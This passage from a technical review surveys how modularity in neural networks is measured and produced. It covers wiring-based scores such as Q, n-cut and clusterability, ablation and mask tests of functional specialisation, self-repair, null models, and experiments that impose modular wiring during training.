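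One of Filan and colleagues' controls suggests that these groups need not have anything to do with concepts. They trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks learned nothing, and none of the 20 was more clusterable than all its shuffles. With only 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and all ten were more clusterable than their shuffles. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, about the same as for clothing (8.69) and digits (8.88). Random pixels contain nothing that people would recognise, so a network can reach the usual level of clusterability without forming any human-like concepts.

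Another experiment gave some evidence that the wiring reflects the structure of the task. The network was given images of two digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same, and the network had to identify the digit. In the other they were unrelated, and it had to give the last digit of their sum, so processing the two halves separately would help. After pruning, the average n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffles for addition and only 0.11 below for identification. But networks trained on a mixture of two unrelated tasks, recognising digits and counting vertical lines, were no more clusterable than networks trained only to count lines. This is evidence against the simple idea that each kind of input gets its own region.

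### How many groups?

Spectral clustering requires someone to choose k, the number of groups, and the choice can reverse the result. When Filan and colleagues tried other values of k on 40 pruned networks, at least 37 networks were more modular than all 320 shuffles with 4, 7 or 10 groups, but none were with two. This is probably because the best way to split a layered network in two is across the middle, separating the early layers from the late ones. Shuffling the weights within each layer doesn't change the total weight that crosses such a split, so a trained network can't score as more modular than its shuffles.

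A common way to choose k is to list the eigenvalues of the Laplacian in order and look for the largest gap. A gap after the fourth eigenvalue indicates four groups. Qian and colleagues used this rule on networks trained to compute four unrelated functions, and it correctly gave four groups when they added noise that grew with each neuron's activity. With noise of constant size, the networks had no clear four-group structure. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) cautions that the rule becomes less effective as groups get noisier or overlap more.

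The rule fails on the example layer because the weights between groups are too strong. Qian and colleagues build their graph from the similarity of neurons' incoming weights, which gives eigenvalues of 0, 0.75, 1 and 1 for the four output neurons. The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the rule gives one group, whereas Q, the n-cut and C all indicate two. The cross-group weights would have to fall from 1 to about 0.5 for the rule to give two.

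Maximising Q also determines the number of groups, because Q corrects for chance and so doesn't automatically favour fewer groups. The Louvain algorithm, which Soligo and colleagues used, moves nodes between groups and merges groups for as long as Q increases. But Fortunato and Barthélemy's *Resolution limit in community detection* showed that Q has a resolution limit, which means that maximising it can merge small groups that are clearly separate. For example, suppose 30 groups of five nodes form a ring, with every node linked to the other four in its group and a single link joining each group to the next. Merging neighbouring groups in pairs gives a higher Q (0.888) than keeping the 30 groups separate (0.876). *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) explains that the expected number of links between two small groups in a large network is less than one (0.73 in this case), so even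 a single link is more than chance predicts.

Fortunato and Barthélemy found that a group is most likely to contain undetected smaller groups if it has about √(2L) internal links or fewer, where L is the number of links in the network. For a network with a million equally strong connections, this threshold is about 1,400 links. If a concept occupies a few neurons, a group that size could contain many undetected concept-sized modules.

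*Identification of Natural Modularity* attempts to remove the choice of scale altogether. It came out of a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, under the guidance of John Wentworth, who proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the world has natural concepts, researchers should be able to find natural modules without first saying how many to look for.

The post's example is a pack of 52 cards in which any two cards that share a suit or a value are linked. Each card has 12 links within its suit and 3 to cards of the same value. Dividing the pack by suit gives an n-cut of 4 × 3/15 = 0.8. (The post gives 0.2, which is the figure for one suit.) Dividing it by value gives 13 × 12/15 = 10.4, and dividing it into two piles of two suits gives 2 × 2/15 ≈ 0.27. Lower scores are better, so the two piles score better than the four suits, and the undivided pack scores best, at 0.

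The proposed solution is to call k a natural number of modules if exactly one division into k groups has the lowest n-cut. Four qualifies because only the division by suit reaches 0.8, while two does not because there are three equally good ways to pair the suits. The post also lists 13, for the division by value, but this is a mistake. Any division into 13 piles has an n-cut of 10.4 if all the cards within each pile are linked to one another, and cutting each suit into three or four pieces can also produce such piles. The definition therefore excludes the division by value, one of the two divisions it was meant to pick out.

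A bigger difficulty is that real networks have arbitrary decimal weights, so exact ties hardly ever occur and nearly every k would count as natural. The post acknowledges this problem but doesn't solve it. A better definition would have to specify when two scores are nearly equal and when two divisions are nearly the same. One commenter doubted that uniqueness was the right criterion, since many other rules would also pick out a division using little information.

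Another commenter suggested dividing the n-cut by k, which gives the probability from Filan and colleagues' lottery. This puts different values of k on a common scale, but it still favours fewer groups. For the cards, the score is 0 for the whole pack, 0.13 for two piles and 0.2 for suits. Q is highest for the suits, at 0.55, compared with 0.37 for two piles and 0.12 for values. But Q is subject to the resolution limit, so none of these scores is a satisfactory scale-free measure.

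### One function, many scores

A more basic problem is that two networks can compute exactly the same function and have different modularity scores. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights then leaves the next layer's input unchanged. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) states the general rule for any hidden ReLU neuron and any positive factor.

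Suppose the four inputs in the worked example are hidden ReLU neurons with another layer before them. Rescaling one of them wouldn't change C, because each sends 90% of its squared weight to its own group. But suppose the fourth neuron had an outgoing weight of 2 to every output, so that only half went to its own group. The other three keep their weights. Multiplying or dividing the fourth neuron's outgoing weights by ten, with the opposite change to its incoming weights, gives these scores for the layer:

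| Fourth neuron's outgoing weights | Q | n-cut | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

All three rows describe the same function. In the first row, the layer looks about as modular as the original example because the neuron that mixes the groups has tiny outgoing weights. In the last row, the layer looks almost completely unmodular because that neuron's outgoing weights dominate the total. A graph of the whole network would also include the incoming weights, which change in the opposite direction, but the two effects do not necessarily cancel out.

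The problem is worst when researchers train a network to lower its n-cut, because training can do this by rescaling neurons without making the network more modular. Filan and colleagues prevented this by resetting the incoming weights and bias of every hidden neuron to a fixed overall size after each training step, and adjusting the outgoing weights to compensate. Qian and colleagues similarly scale each neuron's incoming weights to the same length before looking for groups. Such scaling removes the ambiguity only by convention, because fixing the size of the outgoing weights instead would be just as reasonable and could give a different score.

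Another option is to use edge strengths that rescaling can't change. If a neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, their product is 6. Rescaling by ten changes the weights to 20 and 0.3, but their product is still 6. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) uses such products to score the importance of each weight for pruning, and the same scores could serve as edge strengths in a graph. Measures based on ablation avoid the problem, since switching off a neuron has the same effect however its weights are scaled.

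### Concepts that cross neuron boundaries

A graph whose nodes are neurons can fail to show modules made of directions, even if its edge strengths are perfect. In the first section's example, two neurons store two concepts along arrows at right angles, each tilted 45 degrees from the neurons. Suppose one output depends only on the first concept and another only on the second. Each output must connect to both neurons, with weights of 0.71 and 0.71 for the first output and 0.71 and −0.71 for the second. All four weights have the same absolute value, so Q is 0, the n-cut is 1 and C is 0.5, as in a network with no modules, even though the two concepts never affect each other. Superposition makes this worse, because when there are more concepts than neurons, no division of the neurons could give each concept its own group.

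One response is to build the graph from something other than neurons. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues for describing a network in a way that doesn't depend on how its parameters are written. For example, if one neuron's activation is always a fixed combination of the others', the layer can be rewritten with fewer variables and fewer interactions between them. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) develops this into a practical method that rewrites each layer's activations along directions chosen to interact with as few others as possible, then searches for modules in the graph of those directions.

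The baseline was principal component analysis, a standard technique that picks the directions along which activations vary most. In a small model trained to do modular addition and in a CIFAR-10 classifier, the new directions interacted more sparsely than the baseline's and were easier to interpret. In language models, they interacted more sparsely in some layers but were no easier to interpret. The method also assumes that a layer has no more concepts than dimensions, so it can undo a rotation like the 45-degree one but not superposition.

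## How can modularity be measured from what parts of a network do?

A network's wiring shows which neurons can affect one another, but not what any group of them does. To measure functional specialisation, researchers have to run the network on different tasks, and they usually interfere with it while it runs.

### Disabling one part at a time

Ablation shows whether a part is necessary for a task. The harm is the accuracy that the network loses on that task.

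The simplest way to disable a unit is to set its activation to zero. But some units are rarely at zero, so the network might fail only because this puts it in an unfamiliar state. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two alternatives, which are to replace the activation with its average over ordinary text or with its value on an unrelated input. Both remove the unit's information about the current input while keeping its activation at a more normal level.

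Suppose an experiment gives these results, in percentage points of accuracy lost:

| Disabled units | Harm to task A | Harm to task B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 25 |
| Random groups of the same size (average) | 8 | 8 |

Group 1 looks like a module for task A, and group 2 might be one for task B. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, give a rule for deciding. A group counts as a module only if it meets two conditions:

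- **Necessity:** the harm to its intended task is greater than the average harm from random groups of the same size, plus two standard deviations.
- **Selectivity:** the worst harm to any other task is at most one third of the harm to the intended task.

If the harm from random groups has a standard deviation of 3 points, the threshold for necessity is 14 points, and the harm from each group exceeds it. Group 1 is also selective, because the harm to task B is only 5 points, within the limit of 10. Group 2 is necessary for task B but not selective, because the harm to task A is 20 points, which is above the limit of 8.3 and nearly as large as the harm to task B.

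The test needs the comparison with random groups as well as selectivity. If disabling a third group lowered the score on task A by 6 points and on task B by 1 point, the group would easily pass the one-third rule, even though disabling random units does more damage to task A. The random groups must also be the same size as the tested group, since disabling more units generally does more harm.

Measurement error can also change whether a group passes. If each figure for group 1 is uncertain by 4 points, the harm to task A could be as low as 26 and the harm to task B as high as 9, which is more than a third of 26. Salomone and colleagues also applied a stricter version of their rule, which uses pessimistic figures like these. On Command A+, a large mixture-of-experts model, three of six groups of experts passed the ordinary version, but only one passed the strict version.

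The one-third limit is a convention, and it assumes that a point lost on one task is comparable to a point lost on another. Suppose the intact network scored only 5 points above chance on task B. The 5-point loss from disabling group 1 would then have removed all of the network's ability to do task B, but group 1 would still pass.

The choice of null model also matters. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports that removing the neurons ranked highest for a subject caused large losses on that subject's tasks, whereas removing as many low-ranked neurons caused small ones. That is an easier test than a comparison with random neurons, because the low-ranked neurons were picked for being unimportant. (The paper compares both with random removal as well.)

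### How redundancy hides a module

Ablation can miss a part that contributes to a task if another part can do the same work. Mueller illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so testing one rock at a time would lead to the conclusion that neither broke it. Similarly, if two groups of neurons can each do task A, disabling just one group might leave the score on A unchanged, even if disabling both lowers it by 40 points.

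In other cases, the backup becomes active only when the main part fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport a named athlete played, and disabled one layer at a time. When they disabled an attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens), a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Other late layers, which normally reduce the score of the model's preferred answer, reduced it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the score that disabling them would otherwise have removed. The model had been trained without dropout, so no parts had been disabled during its training.

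Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, saw the same self-repair in several families and sizes of model when they disabled single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The repair was incomplete on average, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes overcorrected.

Self-repair can make a selective module look unselective. If it hid 70% of the harm that ablating group 1 does to task A but none of the harm to task B, the measured harm to task A would fall from 30 points to 9, while the harm to task B would stay at 5. Group 1 would then fail the one-third rule, because 5 is more than a third of 9.

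The obvious remedy is to disable units in combination, but a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and many more sets of three or more. As a compromise, Mueller suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set step by step. Researchers can also switch on a part that would normally be inactive. If the behaviour then appears, the part can cause it, even if the network has a backup. Mueller adds that nobody had yet found a clear case of several active parts in a large language model making each other completely redundant. Usually their effects add up, so disabling one still does some measurable harm.

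### Running one part alone

The reverse test is to disable everything except one part of the network and see whether that part can still do the task. If it can, it is sufficient. When two parts can each do task A alone, both are sufficient and neither is necessary. The input layer is necessary but not sufficient, because every task requires it but it can't do any of them alone.

To run a part alone, a researcher first has to find it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, did this with a learned mask, which keeps some of a network's weights and sets the rest to zero:

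1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Attach an adjustable number lᵢ to each weight. During mask training, keep the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)) and otherwise set it to zero.
3. Train only these numbers, using examples of one subtask. Add a penalty, α Σ lᵢ, which pushes the mask to drop weights that the subtask doesn't need.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above 0.5.

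The surviving weights should be sufficient for the subtask. Inverting the mask tests whether they are necessary, because it removes them and keeps all the others.

In one experiment, a simple feedforward network (one that passes its input straight through the layers) had to add or multiply two numbers and give the last two digits of the answer. With only its addition weights, it scored 100% on addition and 0% on multiplication, adding even when told to multiply. This is good evidence of specialisation, but the separation was incomplete, because accuracy on multiplication fell to 69% without the addition weights.

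A good modular design would also reuse its parts, as a calculator uses the same circuit for every sum. Csordás and colleagues tested this by training a feedforward and a recurrent network to compute two separate sums, a + b and c + d, and found that both networks in effect learned addition twice. The feedforward network received one pair of numbers at a time, so it could have used the same weights for both sums, but it used largely different ones. Removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum to 20% but left the second at 94%. In the recurrent network, which works in steps and could have done one sum after the other, the figures were 2% and 100%.

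To check whether the method had failed to detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that its middle layers couldn't tell the two sums apart. The masks then showed almost complete sharing in those layers.

They found little reuse in image recognition either. A network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. Only the first layer needed to change between tasks, because it could unscramble the pixels and let the later layers work as before. The researchers expected close to 100% sharing in those later layers but found less than 20% while the network still had spare weights. Their explanation is that reuse requires a network to bring different inputs to the same place in the same format, which may be harder to learn than the operation itself.

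A network can therefore store one human concept, such as addition, in several places. Each copy may be easy to recognise, but repairing one would leave the others unchanged.

Masks also have limitations. A mask identifies one sufficient set of weights, and there may be others. When Csordás and colleagues removed the middle-layer weights for one sum but left the input and output layers intact, the network still scored about 90% on both sums, so it must have had other ways to compute that sum. Training a mask is also a kind of learning, and other researchers had shown that masks alone can get useful performance out of random, untrained weights. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues applied masks to only about half of a network's weights. The masked and unmasked layers still worked together in nearly every case, which suggests that the masks had mostly selected computations that were already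 there.

### Testing groups found in the wiring

With masks, researchers start from a task and look for the weights it needs. They can also start from groups of neurons and test whether each group does anything distinctive. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested groups found by spectral clustering, linking neurons either by the weights between them or by how closely their activity was correlated. They split any group that spanned several layers into one group per layer, and compared each with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

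They measured two properties. Importance is the accuracy the network loses when the group is disabled. Coherence is the extent to which a group's neurons respond to the same thing, which they measured in several ways. One was the range of harm across classes:

coherence by class = (largest drop for any class) − (smallest drop for any class)

If disabling a group of neurons lowers accuracy by 40 points on cats and 2 on trucks, the range is 38 points. Another method was to construct an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite all the neurons, they probably detect related features.

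A group with no special role still has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 random groups, so about five of every hundred such groups will do so by luck. Hod and colleagues therefore combined the results for all n groups in a network into one number, the Fisher statistic:

F = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the group's rank among the random groups, expressed as a fraction, and it is lower for more important or coherent groups. F is about 0.98 by chance, and a higher value means that unusually many groups are more important or coherent than the random ones.

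Unusually many groups were highly important, but the typical group often wasn't. In a classifier for small photographs (CIFAR-10), groups based on weights had an F of 1.50, but their average importance was only 0.68, where 1 means equal to random groups. A few of these groups were very important, but most mattered less than random groups of neurons.

The groups usually responded more strongly than random groups to a single constructed image. They did not specialise in classes such as cats or trucks. In every network tested, disabling a group spread the harm more evenly across classes, on average, than disabling random neurons did. The groups may have detected features that many classes share, such as textures or edges. Hod and colleagues caution that neither property guarantees people can understand what a group does, and recommend using the tests to find groups that deserve a closer look.

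### Grouping units by their inputs or their effects

A third approach groups units that behave alike, without using the weights or a chosen task. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, define this similarity in two ways. Two units are similar upstream if the same inputs drive them, and similar downstream if they affect the network's output in the same way.

One upstream measure is the covariance of two units' activations over K inputs:

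S(i, j) = |Σ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

Here hᵢ is the activation of unit i on one input and h̄ᵢ is its average. The score is high if the two units tend to rise and fall together, or if one reliably rises when the other falls.

A downstream measure compares how small changes to each unit affect the network's outputs. For each input, it multiplies unit i's effect on every output by unit j's effect on the same output and adds up the products. It then averages over inputs and ignores the sign. Suppose a network has two outputs, "3" and "8". A small increase in unit 1 changes them by 0 and 2, in unit 2 by 0 and 1, and in unit 3 by 3 and 0. Units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, while units 1 and 3 have a similarity of 0. But units 1 and 3 could be very similar upstream if both respond to the curves that a 3 and an 8 have in common.

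Lange and colleagues tried four such measures, each with and without rescaling, on 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They grouped the units in each layer by maximising Q, the score from the previous section, using similarities in place of connection weights. The upstream measures mostly produced similar groups, as did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between the upstream and downstream groups.

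This matters for finding human-like concepts. People usually name a group of neurons by looking at the inputs that excite it, which is upstream evidence, but an engineer who wants to change the network's behaviour needs to know what the group does downstream. In these networks, upstream and downstream evidence would have led to different groups.

Most of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in 500 untrained networks, so it can't be evidence that training creates modules. The agreement among the upstream measures appeared only with training.

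Their results also suggest why dropout made the wiring of Filan and colleagues' networks more modular. Dropout greatly increased Q in Lange and colleagues' networks too, because it made units within a group behave like near-copies, which are useful when training keeps switching units off at random. These copies raise Q without giving the groups more distinct jobs, and Lange and colleagues say the effect has little to do with the ordinary idea of a module.

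### Overlap between tasks

A common way to compare two tasks is to list the units most important to each and measure how far the lists overlap. The importance scores might come from ablation, from activity or, in a mixture-of-experts model, from how often the router selects each expert. The Jaccard index is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

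The score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Salomone and colleagues found an average score of 0.60 between pairs of languages but only 0.19 between a language and a task. The model therefore used similar experts across languages and different ones for tasks.

The value of J expected by chance depends on the length of the lists. If each task's list contains 16 of 128 experts, two random lists share 2 on average, and J is about 2/30, or 0.07. If each list contains 64, two random lists share 32 on average, and J is about 0.33. A J of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence of shared experts for lists of 16, but no evidence for lists of 64.

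J also has a lower maximum when the lists differ in length. Csordás and colleagues found that multiplication used about 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so J could not have exceeded 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if multiplication had used every addition weight. They therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the length of the shorter list, which gives 1 whenever the longer list contains all of the shorter one.

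Two parts can do the same job with little overlap, as the two copies of addition did using mostly separate weights. Tasks can also overlap heavily without sharing their main computation, because the shared units may do something that every task needs, such as reading the input. If the importance scores come only from activity or routing, the lists show which units are active on a task, but an ablation is needed to show whether the task depends on them.

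### Modules that exchange little information

One proposal is to measure modularity by dividing the network so that its parts exchange as little information as possible. It comes from the researchers who guessed that a network's abstractions may literally be modules. Unlike scores based on weights, this measure would ignore neurons that never become active and would stay the same when neurons are rescaled.

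The usual measure of shared information is mutual information, in bits. If a neuron registers only whether a signal is positive, and the signal is positive half the time, the neuron can receive 1 bit. If the signal is positive nine times out of ten, the neuron receives only 0.47 bits, because the sign is easier to guess.

But two parts can share information without passing any to each other. Suppose one part of a network detects ducks and another detects shadows. Half of the pictures contain a duck and its shadow, and the other half contain neither. The two parts always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit even if they aren't connected.

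The proposed solution combines mutual information with an intervention. A researcher sets part B to values it normally takes, but chooses them without regard to the input, and observes how part C responds:

I(B → C) = Σ P(b) P(c | do(b)) log₂ [P(c | do(b)) / P(c)]

Here do(b) means that the researcher forces B to take the value b. Turning the duck detector on and off doesn't affect the shadow detector, so P(c | do(b)) equals P(c), the logarithm is zero, and the parts exchange 0 bits.

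To score a whole network, the researchers suggested measuring the exchange between the two parts for every possible two-way split, then dividing the average exchange by the smallest. If the average is 6 bits and the smallest is 2, the score is 3.

The proposal is unfinished. The best division might just cut off a single neuron, because one neuron can't send much, and the researchers hadn't decided how to correct for this. A network with two completely separate halves would have a minimum of zero and therefore an infinite score. Trying every division is impossible in a large network, so they would have to rely on samples and approximations that take less computation. When they published the idea, they had tested the formula only on a thought experiment about coin tosses. They were also reconsidering whether to build modules out of neurons, since concepts may correspond to directions in activation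 space.

### A different meaning in disentanglement research

Researchers working on disentanglement try to make a network separately represent the factors that vary in its data, such as pose, lighting and hair colour in photographs of faces. They call a representation modular if each of its dimensions carries information about at most one factor. Two dimensions can therefore both change with pose, as long as neither also changes with another factor, such as lighting.

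This property is close to being a nameable concept, because people wrote the list of factors. Testing for it requires such a list, so it is easiest to test on data whose factors researchers already know.

A high disentanglement score doesn't imply that the network has largely independent parts. One dimension could carry only pose and another only lighting, while the next layer mixes the two in everything it computes. Conversely, a group of fifty neurons could do one task independently of the rest even if every neuron in it responded to several factors. Lange and colleagues call disentanglement an upstream idea because it depends on how inputs drive a network's units, not on what those units do next. They found that upstream and downstream groups of units rarely match, which is a reason not to treat a high disentanglement score as evidence of functional specialisation.

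### Comparison with untrained networks

Random groups of units are a good null model for testing whether one group in a trained network is special, but they can't show whether training produced the structure. To test that, researchers need to apply the same method to an untrained network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why this is necessary. The title refers to a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance findings. The paper reports similar results from a language model with random weights. Using the model's activations, a probe could predict better than guessing whether a film review was positive. The model had learned nothing, but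 its activations still carried some information about the words in the review.

Correcting for the number of tests isn't always enough to remove such results, because some effects are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. The paper lists several other null models that are easy to build. Randomising only one block of layers shows whether a result depends on what that block learned. A partly trained copy shows when the structure appeared. Rotating a layer's activations at random is especially useful for testing claims about individual neurons, because it keeps all the information but spreads it over different axes. If the rotated axes look just as specialised as the original neurons, the specialisation isn't specific to those neurons.

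## Does modular wiring make the parts specialise?

With measures of both wiring and function, researchers can set how modular a network's connections are, train the network, and check whether its modules end up doing different jobs. The result matters because a designer can easily delete the connections between two groups of neurons but has no equally simple way to give each group its own concepts.

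### Image networks with separate branches

Early evidence suggested that it does. The designers of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, split its first two layers into two branches that couldn't exchange information until they rejoined. They did this only to spread the training over two graphics processors, but in the first layer, detectors for black-and-white edges formed in one branch and colour detectors in the other. Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that the same specialisation appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, give other networks two branches, or use a different collection of photographs.

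InceptionV1 has four branches of different sizes in most of its layers. In one layer, all 30 neurons that detect curves, circles, spirals and similar shapes are in a branch with 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If these neurons were placed in the layer at random, the chance of this would be less than one in 10²⁰. Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes this. If a branch starts with slightly more curve detectors, its later neurons can combine curves into circles. This makes curve detectors more useful in that branch, so training produces more of them there.

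Filter size can't be the whole explanation for why the curve detectors are grouped in one branch. That branch uses larger filters than its neighbours, which might suit curves, but a branch with the same filter size in an adjacent layer has no curve detectors and specialises in telling colour from black and white.

It is less clear that the branches caused the specialisation. In networks whose early layers have no branches, the main pattern in the weights between the first two layers already separates colour from black and white. Branches may just make this division easier to see. Voss and colleagues judged neurons by what excites them and didn't disable any branches, so their results don't show which of the network's answers depend on which branch.

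### Two modules and an adjustable number of connections

Béna and Goodman's test with two 25-neuron modules was more controlled, because they knew in advance what each module ought to do. The network had to identify one of the two digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if one was odd and one even. Each module could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit for whether that digit was odd or even.

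The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that were present. Because each module was fully connected inside, Q depended only on p:

Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

| p | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 625 | 0 |
| 11% | 69 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.16% | 1 | 0.498 |

They measured specialisation in three ways:

- **Probing:** train a separate classifier to read each digit from one module's activations.
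- **Ablation:** train a classifier to read the digits from both modules together, then blank out one module and see which digit becomes harder to read.
- **Correlation:** compare a module's activations on pairs of inputs that share one digit, and see which digit makes them more alike when it stays the same.

Each measure is rescaled to run from 0 (no link between a module and a digit) to 1 (the strongest possible link). Suppose a probe predicts the first digit from module A with 91% accuracy and the second with 46%. Guessing would give 10%, so the rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.4, a difference of 0.5 in favour of the first digit. If module B has the same difference in favour of the second digit, the network's specialisation is 0.5.

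All three measures were low for most values of Q and rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of 0.5. Because they agree, the result is less likely to be an artefact of one method. But all three test what information a module holds about the digits, and even the ablation measure relies on a classifier the researchers added rather than on the network's own output.

The finding that specialisation requires "extreme" modularity is partly due to how Q is scaled. Cutting the connections from 69 to 6 in each direction greatly reduces how much information can pass between the modules, but it raises Q only from 0.40 to 0.49. A network with a high Q can therefore still pass a lot of information between its modules.

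### Why separate wiring can fail to separate functions

A module of 25 neurons with 69 outgoing connections can pass on far more than one bit, and fully identifying a digit takes only about 3.3 bits. Training didn't reward the modules for sending as little as possible, and networks with more cross-connections were more accurate.

Information can also spread within a module after it arrives from another. If module A has a single connection to module B, its signal reaches one neuron in B at the first step. That neuron connects to all the others in B, so the signal can reach the whole module one step later. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) proposes that structural modularity leads to functional modularity only if these multi-step paths also respect the boundaries between modules. This is a suggestion for future experiments, but it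 fits what Béna and Goodman saw when they measured specialisation at every step. In networks with many cross-connections, specialisation collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the images were noisy, each step brought new information worth sharing, and specialisation continued to fall.

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the task and the size of the modules to find out what does produce specialisation. Separate inputs helped a lot. When each module received only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of cross-connections. When both modules received both digits, cutting those connections mattered less, because each module already had all the information it needed for the whole task. Specialisation then depended mainly on module size, and appeared when each module was too small to recognise both digits.

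Specialisation also requires a task with parts worth separating. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, since recognising one then revealed the other. It was stronger when the researchers replaced the digits with letters and gave each module a different set of letters.

A bottleneck of five neurons between the modules and the output also increased specialisation, perhaps because it left less of the computation to the output layer. Giving each module its own output, and taking the answer from the more confident module, reduced specialisation. One module often took over the final decision, which required information about both digits. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that this division, in which one module decides and the other supplies context, is also a kind of specialisation, though their measures don't detect it.

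Limited resources help modules specialise because a network with spare neurons loses little by doing the same work twice. The networks of Csordás and colleagues, for example, in effect learned addition twice. Limits may even make preset modules unnecessary. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) found that when networks without preset modules learned several tasks, a penalty on weights produced task-specific groups of weights, mostly in later layers.

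### Rewarding modular wiring during training

Golechha and colleagues tested modular wiring in a wider range of networks. They divided the neurons of a layer into four equal groups before training and changed the loss, the number that training tries to lower:

loss = prediction error − λC

Here C is the clusterability score, the share of squared weight inside the clusters, and λ sets how much modularity counts relative to accuracy. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 photographs gave a C of only 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5. With four clusters, the new loss raised C in the language model Pythia-70m from 0.24 to 0.97 after two passes through the fine-tuning data. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) could still do modular addition perfectly with almost no weight between its clusters.

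To see what each cluster did, Golechha and colleagues ran it with the others disabled, then ran the network without it. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, and another could recognise ships almost by itself. But the modular wiring had not made the clusters more specialised than groups of neurons in an ordinary network, which also favoured particular classes.

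The language models gave no better results. When the researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma on chemistry questions, no cluster specialised in a category of question in either the clustered or the ordinary version, and the clustered version performed worse. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia on Wikipedia text, usually no cluster could handle a given example alone, with or without modular wiring.

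One GPT-2 result isn't good evidence for either specialisation or redundancy, because the paper interprets the same figures in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, only one or two of the clustered model's four clusters could solve most examples alone, which would suggest specialisation. According to an appendix, three of the four could often do so, which would suggest redundancy.

The clustered networks did have smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues found the circuit for each class by repeatedly removing connections that made no difference to that class until only the necessary ones remained. On CIFAR-10, the circuits in ordinary networks had 61% more parameters on average than those in clustered networks. The researchers argue that the loss pushing some weights towards zero doesn't fully explain this, since they count only 1,024 connections between clusters among the network's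 271,424 parameters. The correct figure is 3,072, because the layer has 64 by 64 weights divided into four equal groups, but that is still only about 1% of the network. Unless the circuits were themselves tiny, training must have reorganised them.

A smaller circuit leaves less to inspect, but it doesn't necessarily contain more recognisable concepts. For example, the clustered transformer that did modular addition seems to have represented numbers as combinations of sine and cosine waves, as an ordinary transformer does, and few people would recognise that method as addition.

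Béna and Goodman's experiments suggest a reason for the lack of specialisation. The new loss applies to individual weight matrices, so the other layers can still mix information from the whole input before passing it to every cluster. Similarly, when both modules in Béna and Goodman's experiments received both digits, each could do the whole task unless it was very small.

### A second test of clustered networks

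Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, trained clustered networks of this kind on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and compared them with ordinary networks and with networks that select one module for each image. The networks that select a module keep the most active one on and silence the other three. Extra terms in the loss, which don't use the class labels, favour a clear winner for each image and roughly equal use of the modules overall.

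The researchers measured how much information the most active module gave about an image's class. With four equally used modules, the maximum is 1.39 in natural-logarithm units. They also disabled each module and compared the harm to classes for which it was usually the most active with the harm to all other classes.

| Network | Accuracy | Information about class | Extra harm to own classes, second layer | Extra harm to own classes, third layer |
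|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.036 | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Modular wiring | 57.7% | 0.049 | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| One module per image | 57.8% | 0.649 | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |

The effect of modular wiring depends on the measure. It barely increased the information about class, but it roughly doubled the extra harm from ablation in both layers. This suggests that Golechha and colleagues' conclusion that it adds no specialisation is too strong, although the ablation figures come from only one network of each kind.

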